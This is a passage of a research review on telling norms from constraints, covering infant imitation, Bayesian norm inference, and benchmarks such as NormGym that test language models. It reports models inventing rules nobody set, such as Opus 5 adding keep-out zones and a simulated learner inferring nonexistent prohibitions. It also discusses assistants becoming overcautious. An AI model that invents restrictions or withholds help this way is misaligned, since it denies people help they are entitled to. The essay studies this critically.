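By their first birthday, infants also take constraints into account when they decide what to copy. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, showed 32 infants a toy dog and a cardboard house with a door and a wide chimney. An adult walked the dog up to the door, paused, and then made it leap through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the infants and wide open for the rest. Every infant then got a turn with the dog, with the door open.

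When the dog could have used the door, 13 of the 16 infants (81 percent) put it through the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of 16 (44 percent) when the door was locked. György Gergely and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in 14-month-olds, who watched a woman switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, 69 percent of the infants used their own heads if her hands had been free, but only 21 percent did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders.

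Schwier and colleagues think that infants understand the reasons behind a choice. If the door was locked, that fully explains why the demonstrator used the chimney, so an infant whose own door is open can ignore the chimney. If the door was open, the demonstrator must have had some other reason, and the infant copies the choice without knowing that reason. In the same way, a newcomer who knows that the villagers have no boats has no reason to copy their millet diet.

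The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The two groups of infants differed reliably only on their second try, after they had seen the whole demonstration again, and most infants in both groups also used the door at some point. The adult had also made the constraint obvious by tapping on the door and saying it was closed. A visitor to a village gets no such help, and the constraint there is often the lack of something, such as a boat.

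### Overlooking circumstances

Adults can underestimate the effect of a constraint even when they know about it. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays about Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Even students who knew that the writer had no choice about which side to argue judged, on average, that the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. Psychologists call this tendency to explain constrained behaviour by character the *correspondence bias*, or the *fundamental attribution error*.

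Children prefer this kind of explanation from an early age. *The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* found that when young children explained why a classmate often spoke up in class discussions, they mentioned the classmate's own qualities much more than outside circumstances. Such explanations are sometimes right, since some children do talk more because they are talkative. Pointing out external causes can reduce the preference. *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities* reports that doing so helps children see a low-status group as disadvantaged rather than inferior.

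People also tend to assume that what is common is right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews the evidence, including a study in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was "not allowed", although nobody had mentioned a rule.

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, argue that people make this inference partly because of how they explain things. For example, the first explanation that comes to mind for giving roses on Valentine's Day is that roses are beautiful. According to Tworek and Cimpian, the custom has more to do with businesses that needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with mild Februaries. Someone who thinks only of the beauty may feel that the flower had to be a rose, and therefore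 that people ought to give roses. Knowing about the imports makes it easy to imagine a different custom.

They tested this in five studies with 629 people. In the first, 122 adults read short news items about common American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and rated how much things should be this way. They also rated how much they agreed with explanations of other customs, such as that toothpaste contains mint because the tingle makes teeth feel clean. People who agreed more with such inherent explanations approved more of the habits, with a correlation of 0.30. In a similar study of 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation was 0.45. A study of another 112 adults found the link for common behaviour, such as giving roses, but not for uncommon behaviour, such as giving sweaters, so a general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain the link.

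The other two studies changed the explanations to test whether people's approval would change too. In one, 267 adults read about familiar customs. Some read strongly worded claims that the customs were accidents of history or products of advertising, while the rest read no explanation. Those who had read the claims then rated common habits 5.45 on average on a nine-point approval scale, compared with 5.78 for the others, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In the last study, 48 children heard inherent explanations for three customs and historical ones for three others. A child might hear that brides wear white because white is really bright, or because an important queen once did. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.74 after inherent explanations and 0.66 after historical ones, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

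These effects are small, and none of the studies tested whether people mistake a constraint for a norm. The outside causes were historical accidents, so participants didn't have to judge whether people could have acted differently. Thinking it good that Americans eat pizza is also a much weaker judgment than believing that they would blame someone who didn't. Still, the results suggest how the mistake could begin. A newcomer who sees the villagers eating millet but doesn't know the price of a boat is more likely to think millet is the proper thing to eat there.

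People can also learn a local custom without coming to think it right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children saw a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood whose residents behaved either well or badly. The children guessed how people there would act in new situations, and adjusted their own behaviour when they were in that neighbourhood but not elsewhere. Their views of how people ought to behave stayed the same.

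### Norms as shared causes

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) separates norms from the desires of the people who follow them by starting from the idea that a desire belongs to one person, while a norm applies to everyone in the same setting.

They imagine a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. One diner carries her tray across the room to a rack, perhaps because she likes to be tidy or because there is a rule. A second diner leaves his tray on the table, and a third tells him off. The third diner's anger is evidence of a rule, which would also explain why the first diner returned her tray, though it is not evidence about whether she likes tidiness. The visitor can therefore combine evidence from different people's behavior, even though their tastes differ.

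The combining follows Bayes' rule:

P(*N* | *A*) = P(*N*) P(*A* | *N*) / [P(*N*) P(*A* | *N*) + P(¬*N*) P(*A* | ¬*N*)]

Here *N* means that the norm exists, ¬*N* means that it doesn't, and *A* is what the visitor saw. She becomes more confident that the norm exists if *A* is more likely with the norm than without it.

To use the rule, the visitor needs some idea of how norms lead to actions. Tan and Ong consider three models, illustrated here with a taboo on eating fish. In the *fully connected* model, the taboo makes a villager want fish less and also directly discourages her from eating it when she still wants it. In the *joint effect* model, she wants fish as much as she would without the taboo, but the taboo discourages her from eating it. In the *desire mediation* model, the taboo affects what she eats only by changing what she wants.

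Tan and Ong tested these models on 200 Americans, who read two stories online. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy either objects or walks on. For each story, about three-quarters of the participants estimated the probabilities used in the models, such as how likely Avery is to drop the paper if he wants to and there is a norm against it. The rest judged how likely the norm and the desires were once they knew what the characters had done. Tan and Ong compared these judgements with the models' results. The table gives the correlations, including those for two simpler models.

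| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants became less confident in the norm when the first character broke it, and more confident again when the second character objected. They combined evidence from both characters, as the theory predicts.

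The results are less clear on how people think norms work. When Tan and Ong asked directly, participants said that a norm changes what people want and also affects what they do regardless of what they want. Only the fully connected model allows both effects. It fit best of the three for litter but worst for trays, where a model with no norm did equally well. Tan and Ong suggest that a norm's direct effect is easier to see when the norm stops people from doing what they want. That may be right, though returning a tray is also a nuisance that people might want to avoid.

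The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. In each story, a model had to match only eight average judgements, and its input probabilities came from other participants. Many participants were also already sure that the norms existed before they read what anyone did, so reading about conforming behaviour could do little to raise their confidence.

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, avoided this last problem by inventing groups that nobody knew. In each of three experiments, 32 people watched groups of cartoon characters move to the corners of a screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. Before anyone moved, participants put the chance of a norm at about 50 percent. In the third experiment, the average estimate was 32 percent after one of four characters moved in a straight line and the rest jumped, 57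 percent after two moved in a straight line, 75 percent after three, and 85 percent after all four.

The best model in that experiment was one in which norms don't affect desires, which goes against Tan and Ong's conclusion. Duan and colleagues point out that people grow up with norms about litter and come to want clean streets, whereas nobody had time to internalise a norm about moving in straight lines. If so, a villager and a newcomer could both understand a taboo correctly but differently, because the villager knows it has shaped her own tastes.

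Both sets of experiments offered people only two explanations, a norm and a desire. Duan and colleagues didn't ask whether the cartoon characters *could* have jumped. If all four had moved in a straight line because they were too heavy to jump, the participants would have seen the same thing.

### A society of learning agents

Tan later extended the model to whole groups. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a simulated world in which agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster where there are more of them and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow a set of norms, and a learner watches them for 300 steps while gathering apples itself.

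The norms are either *prohibitions* or *obligations*. A prohibition consists of an action and an outcome that the action must not produce, such as a rule against moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a required outcome and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. In the village, "nobody may eat fish" would be a prohibition, and "whoever catches fish must give some to the widows by nightfall" would be an obligation.

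The learner begins with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each of them a low probability. After every step it updates each one:

P*ₜ*₊₁(ν) ∝ P*ₜ*(ν) × P(*what the others did* | ν)

P(*a* | ν) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*; ν))

Here ν is a possible norm, and *Q*(*a*; ν) is the long-run value of action *a* to an agent who follows that norm. The second line is the familiar choice formula with β set to 1. An agent is more likely to pass up an easy apple if a rule forbids taking it, so seeing an agent do this makes the rule more probable.

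Two shortcuts keep this manageable. The learner assumes that the others already know the norms and all follow the same ones, so it doesn't have to guess what each of them believes. It also updates each norm as if it were the only one. Otherwise it would have to compare about 300 billion billion possible combinations of 68 norms.

With five norms in force, the learner came to believe most of them within 300 steps. Earlier programs, which learned by trial and error from rewards and punishments, needed millions of steps. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the earlier programs started without a model of the world. Oldenburg and Tan's learner has a reasonably accurate model of the world and of the other agents, and every agent gets the same reward for an apple. It therefore starts out knowing most of what the newcomer has to find out about the villagers' abilities and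 desires.

Even with these advantages, the learner inferred many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had identified 83 percent of the real norms on average with at least 95 percent confidence, but only 32 percent of the norms it inferred at that confidence level were real. These figures imply about four correct inferences and about nine false ones. The false inferences built up over time, and the share that were correct fell from 47 percent after 75 steps to 32 percent by the end. When only one norm was in force, just 6 percent of the norms inferred at that confidence level were real.

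Some of these errors are harmless, because many of the possible norms overlap. A learner that believes in a duty to clean the river at 30 percent dirt may also come to believe in a duty to clean it at 40 percent. Others are more serious. Learners sometimes inferred a nonexistent rule against moving when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so nobody ever moved under that condition. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". It is close to the error of reading a constraint as a norm, since the learner inferred a rule from the absence of an action that nobody had had the opportunity to take.

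Oldenburg and Tan write that the learner also often took a norm to be non-existent when it was merely hard to satisfy. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaner around the map. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4. An observer of poor families might make the same mistake about the duty to feed guests, if the families believe in it but have no food to spare.

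In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because a novice could learn it from all five others. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied only to a certain role, so a novice might have only one agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. This second cause comes from the program's design, so the result is weak evidence that obligations are harder to pass on than prohibitions in real societies.

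Finally, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agent to learn from. The learners still came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An agent that was unsure whether a rule existed would sometimes follow it just in case, and the others took this as evidence that the rule existed, so a mistaken belief could become true. If several families moved to the village, wrongly assumed that eating fish was taboo, and stopped doing it, their children might grow up with a real taboo. However, the simulated agents could not ask one another about the rules, and the programmers had built in a penalty for breaking any rule an agent believed in.

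### Droughts and prices are shared too

Tan and Ong's approach depends on norms being shared while desires vary from person to person. But people can also share constraints, such as a drought or a high price. If the rains fail, nobody in the district plants maize, and if fuel becomes too expensive, no boat leaves the harbour. People can also share a taste if they all grew up with the same food.

The definition of a norm in Oldenburg and Tan's program doesn't rule out cases where people are unable to break the rule. The learner's initial confidence in a norm is the probability that everyone's behaviour will fit the rule at least a certain share of the time. In a village without boats, everyone's behaviour always fits the rule "don't eat fish". Bicchieri's definition would exclude this case, because it also requires people to believe that others think they ought to follow the rule.

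A correct model of the environment would prevent part of the problem. If the learner knows there are no boats, a meal of millet is no evidence of a taboo against fish. If it wrongly believes that every household has a boat, it makes the same mistake as the robot that watched one villager and inferred that she disliked fish. It makes the mistake faster when it watches a group, because it treats ten effects of the same shortage as ten separate pieces of evidence for a norm.

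The newcomer usually doesn't know whether fish is available. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a taboo, a 30 percent chance of a shortage that keeps everyone from getting fish, and a 10 percent chance that everyone dislikes it. These are independent, so more than one can be true, and any of them would stop all ten households from eating fish. If none is true, each household has an even chance of liking fish, and the chance that none of the ten likes it is 1 in 1,024.

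The prior probability that at least one of the three shared causes is present is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.496. After she sees no fish anywhere, the probability of a taboo is therefore about 0.2 / 0.496, or 40 percent. If she considered only a taboo and individual tastes, the same observation would make her 99.6 percent sure of a taboo.

The table shows how further evidence would change this. In the last three rows, she still doesn't know whether fish is available, but a cousin from the city gives a villager some fish. The chance that the villager would eat it in front of her neighbours is 10 percent if there is a taboo and 40 percent if there isn't. If the villager does eat it in front of them, the chance that someone would scold her is 60 percent if there is a taboo and 2 percent if there isn't.

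| What the newcomer learns | Probability of a taboo |
|---|---|
| Nobody eats fish | 40% |
| Nobody eats fish, and nobody can get any | 20% |
| Nobody eats fish, though it is cheap and easy to get | 71% |
| Nobody eats fish, but one villager eats her cousin's gift | 14% |
| The same, and a neighbour scolds her | 83% |
| The same, and nobody who sees it objects | 6% |

If there is a shortage, it fully explains why nobody eats fish, so the probability she gives a taboo returns to the 20 percent she started with. This doesn't mean there is no taboo. If fish is easy to get, a taboo becomes the most likely explanation, but a shared dislike could still be the reason.

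The scolding gives evidence for a taboo that a better map of the lake can't give, because people rarely scold someone for getting something scarce or for liking a food they dislike themselves. If everyone sees a villager eat the food and nobody objects, that is strong evidence against a taboo, though a neighbour may keep quiet out of friendship or fear. If nobody saw the villager eat it, the lack of a reaction isn't evidence either way.

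Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their simulations, but they note that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it. In *NormGym*, a forbidden move remains possible but brings a public sanction, so a learner gets this evidence directly.

In a real village, the newcomer also has to interpret the reaction. Neighbours who believe that the lake's fish are poisonous might shout at the villager to stop because they are worried, not because they disapprove. If the chance of such an outcry without a taboo were 30 percent instead of 2 percent, hearing one would raise the probability of a taboo from 14 percent to only 25 percent. The newcomer would learn more from what the neighbours say next, because they would stop warning the villager once they learned that the fish was safe, but would continue to reproach someone who broke a taboo.

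She may also never see such a scene, because nobody can break a taboo against fish if nobody can get any. If the scolding convinces her that there is a taboo, she still won't know whether the villagers have boats. A taboo is enough to explain why nobody eats fish, so the chance that there is also a shortage is the same 30 percent as before she arrived.

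## How well do current language models tell the permitted from the possible?

Oldenburg and Tan's learner could choose only from the 68 norms its programmers listed. A large language model can propose any rule that words can express, and its training text describes the manners of many places.

Language models' knowledge of norms is uneven. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' ratings of how acceptable people find various kinds of behaviour with survey answers from different societies. The models understated how much societies differ. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about many kinds of behaviour, though considerably better for vulgar behaviour. The survey used convenience samples, so some of the apparent errors may come from the survey rather than the models. Still, a model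 that has to act in an unfamiliar place may not already have the local rule, and may need to learn it there.

### A café with a hidden rule

In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues test whether language models can tell the permitted from the possible. The model controls a newcomer who moves around a small grid laid out as a café, among five to nine other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. A program controls the other agents, which have errands of their own. One norm is in force, and nobody tells the newcomer what it is.

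The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. A model might know from its training that people queue at a counter, but it would not know that the queue must bend two steps to the left.

When an agent makes a forbidden move, it loses 20 points and a red cross, visible to everyone, appears for one step. Each errand earns 10 points and each step takes away 0.1. A newcomer who finished both errands in 15 steps but broke the norm once would end with −1.5 points, while one who took ten extra steps to comply would end with 17.5.

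The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe sanctions. At every step the model chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze its last guess and give it to the model as a guide for three new rounds in the café and three somewhere else, such as a bank or a library. In these rounds the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck. A round counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without violating the norm.

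The table gives the percentage of successful rounds in the café.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
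| Coordination (16) | The queue zigzags away from the counter | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The errands were easy, and Opus 5 completed 96 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so it failed mostly because it had not worked out the norm rather than because it could not follow it. In the unfamiliar places, the three models scored 51.3, 40.7 and 16.7 percent. Four smaller models that anyone can download (Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) scored between 0 and 3.3 percent in the café.

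The human figure of 88 percent is based on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the task, and the typical person may have done much worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, but nobody seems to have published those models' scores on this test.

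Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning systems from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler version learned to finish every errand in the café but satisfied the norm in only 6.7 percent of rounds. With penalties for violations and collisions, its success rate rose only to 8.0 percent, and it completed only about a tenth of its errands. It spent more than half its steps standing still, which can avoid penalties even if the system hasn't worked out what causes them.

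### Whose mistakes the models learned from

To track what the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written belief for accuracy. Thirty people checked 300 of these grades, agreeing with about 70 percent and disagreeing with 14 percent. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although their newcomers kept breaking norms and getting sanctioned for it.

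The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with learning from their own mistakes.

Some of this pattern is reasonable. A sanction shows which move is forbidden, while a compliant move usually fits many possible rules. If an agent leaves by the right-hand door and nothing happens, the left door may be forbidden, or the bottom one. But a red cross on another agent is as reliable as one on oneself, so a good learner should give them similar weight. The test's design may explain part of the gap. Other agents' crosses appear in the picture given to the model, but the prompt seems to state the newcomer's own sanctions in words as well, which makes them harder to miss.

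One case is hard to excuse this way. GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none was sanctioned. The model's memory covered only the last ten steps, but at about three moves a step it would have held around 30 counterexamples. Every violation in this world brings a cross, so one counterexample should have been enough to reject the rule. The model dropped it only at step 96, when its own newcomer was penalised.

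The newcomer in the village would make the same mistake if she decided fish was taboo, watched her neighbours eat it 173 times without anyone objecting, and changed her mind only when somebody scolded her about something else. In the earlier example, a single such meal lowered the probability of a taboo to 6 percent.

### Habits and invented rules

A newcomer who copied whatever the others did could sometimes pass this test without understanding the norm. Li and colleagues therefore took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit. For some norms the agents all left by the same door, and for others they paused after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the enforced rule.

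This is fairly good evidence that the model can distinguish a custom from a norm when the norm is easy for it. It did worse on the two norms that forbade using a door. In one of those cases, it interpreted the pauses as a system of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule against using the door. Some decline was likely even without the added habit, because the researchers had picked norms on which the model had scored perfectly, and chance alone would lower some of those scores on a second try.

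Many of the rules in the models' final statements were not part of the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules in every statement, including its own, which weakens this analysis. It classified 43 percent of Opus 5's rules as invented, meaning that the norm neither included nor implied them, and another 29 percent as repeating the instructions. It classified 34 percent of its own rules as at least partly correct.

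About two-fifths of Opus 5's invented rules concerned zones. For a norm about queueing, for instance, it described the queue correctly but added that agents must leave by a certain route and keep clear of the doorways and a display. Li and colleagues don't trace where these rules came from. Opus 5 plausibly inferred them because nobody happened to walk in those places, in which case it made the same error as the algorithm that would forbid a square merely because it lay off the villager's path to the well.

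The scoring hardly discourages inventing prohibitions. A newcomer who imagines a keep-out zone takes a few extra steps, and the mistake affects the success rate only if it stops an errand or leads to a real violation. Outside the café, such errors could do more harm. An assistant that invented a taboo on fish might never tell people without boats that a nearby charity lends them.

### Training on other norms

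Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. One version practised picking the right norm from a list, another choosing permitted moves, a third judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm, and a fourth both choosing and judging.

All the trained models got better at their exercises. The version that practised judging other agents' moves, for example, went from 53 percent correct, which is close to guessing, to 80 percent. But it still failed every round of the full test, as the untrained model had. The version that practised both choosing and judging did best on that test, passing seven of 51 rounds (13.7 percent). The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others. It is hard to predict from a model this small how larger ones would respond to the same training, and Li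 and colleagues tried nothing larger.

### What the café leaves untested

NormGym separates what is possible from what is permitted more clearly than any other test described here, but it does so partly by making it easy to tell what is possible. The walls are visible, the prompt explains how agents move, and all agents have the same abilities. Everyone in the café can afford to order, and no door needs a key that some agents lack. If nobody uses the left door, the newcomer doesn't have to consider whether the other agents are unable to use it.

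Every round of the test also has a norm, and the model has to state at each step what it thinks the norm is. A model that assumed a rule behind everything would therefore never encounter a community where that assumption was wrong. The test gives little evidence about whether a model would mistake a constraint for a norm, and even less about the reverse mistake, because the newcomer gets no chance to "help" anyone past an obstacle.

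The café is also unusually informative because sanctions are public, immediate and certain, and someone always breaks the rule. In a village where everyone obeys, a model that learns mainly from its own violations would have to offend people to learn the norms.

### Choices that reveal no preference

Other experiments use only text and test more directly what models infer from people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices don't show that anyone likes Tenits better, because 12 of either currency is worth more than 11 of the other. Similarly, a villager who takes a full bowl of millet over a smaller bowl of fish hasn't shown that she prefers millet.

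The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency that people had supposedly chosen. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, about as large as in a companion study where people did favour one currency and took 11 of it over 12 of the other. GPT-4o treated the uninformative choices as a sign of what people preferred in every answer.

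However, the prompt's wording encouraged this mistake by presenting the choices as examples of how people "tend to treat them differently." A human reader who assumed the examples were relevant might also reasonably conclude that people like Tenits, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not ask any humans. The experiment does show that the models did not use the sizes of the payments to correct a misleading introduction.

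In another of their studies, models read about an experiment in which people had accepted or refused gambles. The models copied the participants' attitudes to loss about equally whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. The copying weakened when GPT-4o considered all the gambles together, and then appeared only where gains and losses were equal, so copying had no disadvantage. These results may not hold for newer models, which have long superseded both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

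### Impossible and merely unlikely

A model needs some grasp of what is possible before it can recognise when people cannot do something. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people readily tell improbable events from impossible ones, and both from events that make no sense.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. All were *base models*, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences, one describing an unlikely event and the other an impossible one. In one pair, the unlikely sentence has an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the impossible one has the car's brake giving the ticket.

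Every model tested scored at or below chance when the impossible word suited the topic, as "brake" suits cars, and the possible word did not. The models often gave the impossible word the higher probability. Larger models did no better. In one family of models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), performance on this comparison never rose above chance during training.

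But a word can have a high probability just because the topic has come up, even if the event described is impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the models' internal activity instead. They took pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with snow and one about chilling it with fire, and subtracted the activity for one from the activity for the other. They averaged many of these differences to get a direction that represented "improbable rather than impossible". They could then classify a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

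In models with at least two billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as sentence probabilities, and sometimes much better. It also worked on pairs designed to mislead. So even fairly small models represent the difference between impossible and unlikely, though their word predictions don't reliably reflect it. The largest model in this study had 13 billion parameters, and much more capable models have since replaced it and those that Michaelov and colleagues tested.

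This work helps little with the village. Michaelov and colleagues used impossible sentences that all gave an object a role only a living thing can fill, and Lepori and colleagues added sentences about events that break laws of physics or biology. Catching fish is possible in that sense for everyone, but whether a particular family can do it depends on whether it can afford a boat.

People's words can also mislead a model. A villager who says "we can't eat fish" may mean that they have none or that it is forbidden, and "you must have a boat" states a practical need, not a duty. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested whether models classified sentences as obligations. Without words such as "must", most models classified fewer than half of the items in one set as obligations, and with such words most classified more than 90 percent that way. A model with this bias could easily mistake a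 statement of practical need for a moral rule.

### Effort or circumstances

Psychologists' work on how people explain behaviour has inspired tests for language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes one for the fundamental attribution error. The model explains a controversial act twice, once as the person who did it and once as an onlooker. The error is greatest if the first explanation attributes the act to the situation and the second attributes it to the person's character.

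Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B why a named person had succeeded or failed at something, such as passing a programming class. The models could choose effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck. The researchers scored the answers as

*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck))

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to that answer. If a model gives effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1, then *d* is 0.4, and it leans towards explaining the outcome by the person.

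Aya, the smallest model, relied mostly on difficulty and luck, whereas the other two relied most on effort. When a second person in the story had also failed, all three models attributed more of the failure to the first person's effort or ability, even though two failures would suggest a hard task.

The answers also varied with the nationality, race, religion and sex indicated in the prompts. Raj and colleagues conclude that the models favour dominant groups, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. For example, the models mostly attributed the outcomes of both white and Black men to outside causes. The prompts gave so little information that no answer was right or wrong. They can show that a model treats two names differently, but not whether it overlooks circumstances it has information about. Newer models have superseded all three.

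More information seems to help. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) found biases in how three older models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, weighed personal and situational causes when they classified social media messages. Adding the writer's goal and the message's context to the prompt reduced these biases and made the classifications more accurate.

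Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models, a newer and much wider selection that includes the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Llama families, among others. Their questions do have reference answers, because two psychologists judged each case and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. In one scenario, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, not knowing that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who does know chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows obeys. The model rates how responsible and how blameworthy each of the three is on a four-point scale.

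The best model, Grok-4.3, which a newer Grok has since replaced, gave the psychologists' answer 58 percent of the time. The psychologists had agreed on 87 percent of the original questions, and the researchers dropped the rest, so hard cases alone don't explain the models' errors.

Yu and colleagues then examined five small models, of one to eight billion parameters, to see which features of a case affected the answer. Three features are close to this report's distinctions. *Obligation* is whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm, *controllability* is whether she was able to, and *voluntariness* is whether she acted freely or under pressure. In the larger models, the researchers could read obligation from the internal activity with close to 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy for the other two varied more from model to model.

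They also altered the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken each feature. Changing obligation moved judgements of responsibility and blame in the expected direction in all five models, while changing controllability rarely had a clear effect. If this holds for larger models, a model might blame a mother for missing her child's appointments because she had a duty to attend, and give too little weight to the fact that she could not get there. But an effect counted only if it shifted the answer on more than half of the questions, so controllability may have had a real influence that was too small to count.

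### Poverty or values

No published study seems to test directly whether language models explain a group's behaviour by its poverty or by its values. The experiments on attribution come closest, but they concern individuals, and the outside causes they consider are luck and the difficulty of an exam rather than poverty.

Research on models and poverty has addressed other questions. *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (2024) gave models stories about a poor person in a conflict, such as a laid-off worker who hacks the unemployment system to get more support, and had them judge who was in the wrong. A model could excuse the worker and still misunderstand why poor people do what they do. *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026) reports that ChatGPT favours wealthier, Western regions when it answers questions about places. A model with that bias might also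 be quick to blame a poor region's customs for its problems, but the study did not test how ChatGPT explains people's behaviour.

A direct test would need cases in which researchers had already established why people did not do something, such as that of the men in Liebow's study who turned down a day's work. The test would also need to change the names and details, because a model trained on the book could give the right explanation from memory.

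## What should a system do when it cannot tell?

A system may have to act even when it can't tell poverty from values. Suppose an AI assistant does the weekly shopping for a family that has never bought meat, and this week a voucher from the shop would pay for a chicken. From the family's budget, the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that they go without meat because of money and a 30 percent chance that they have a norm against eating it. If the reason is money, the chicken is a benefit of 4 to the family. If the reason is a norm, receiving it is a harm of 20 on the same scale. The assistant could also ask first, which would bother the family slightly, a loss of 0.5.

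- Buying it: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2
- Not buying it: 0
- Asking first: 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3

Asking works best because a family with a norm can say no. An assistant that buys the chicken without asking risks mistaking a norm for a constraint, and one that never mentions the voucher risks mistaking a constraint for a norm. The first mistake is five times as bad here, but the family will complain about it. The family won't complain about the second, because it won't know about the voucher. An assistant that learns only from complaints will therefore become too cautious, which hurts poor families.

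Let *p* be the chance that money is the reason. Buying the chicken without asking is better than asking only if the expected harm, 20 × (1 − *p*), is smaller than the burden of asking, which means *p* must be above 97.5 percent. The value of the chicken doesn't affect this threshold, because a family that wants one gets it either way. In general, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the burden of asking and *L* is the loss if the family doesn't want the meat.

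| Cost of asking | Loss from unwanted meat | Buy unasked only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% |
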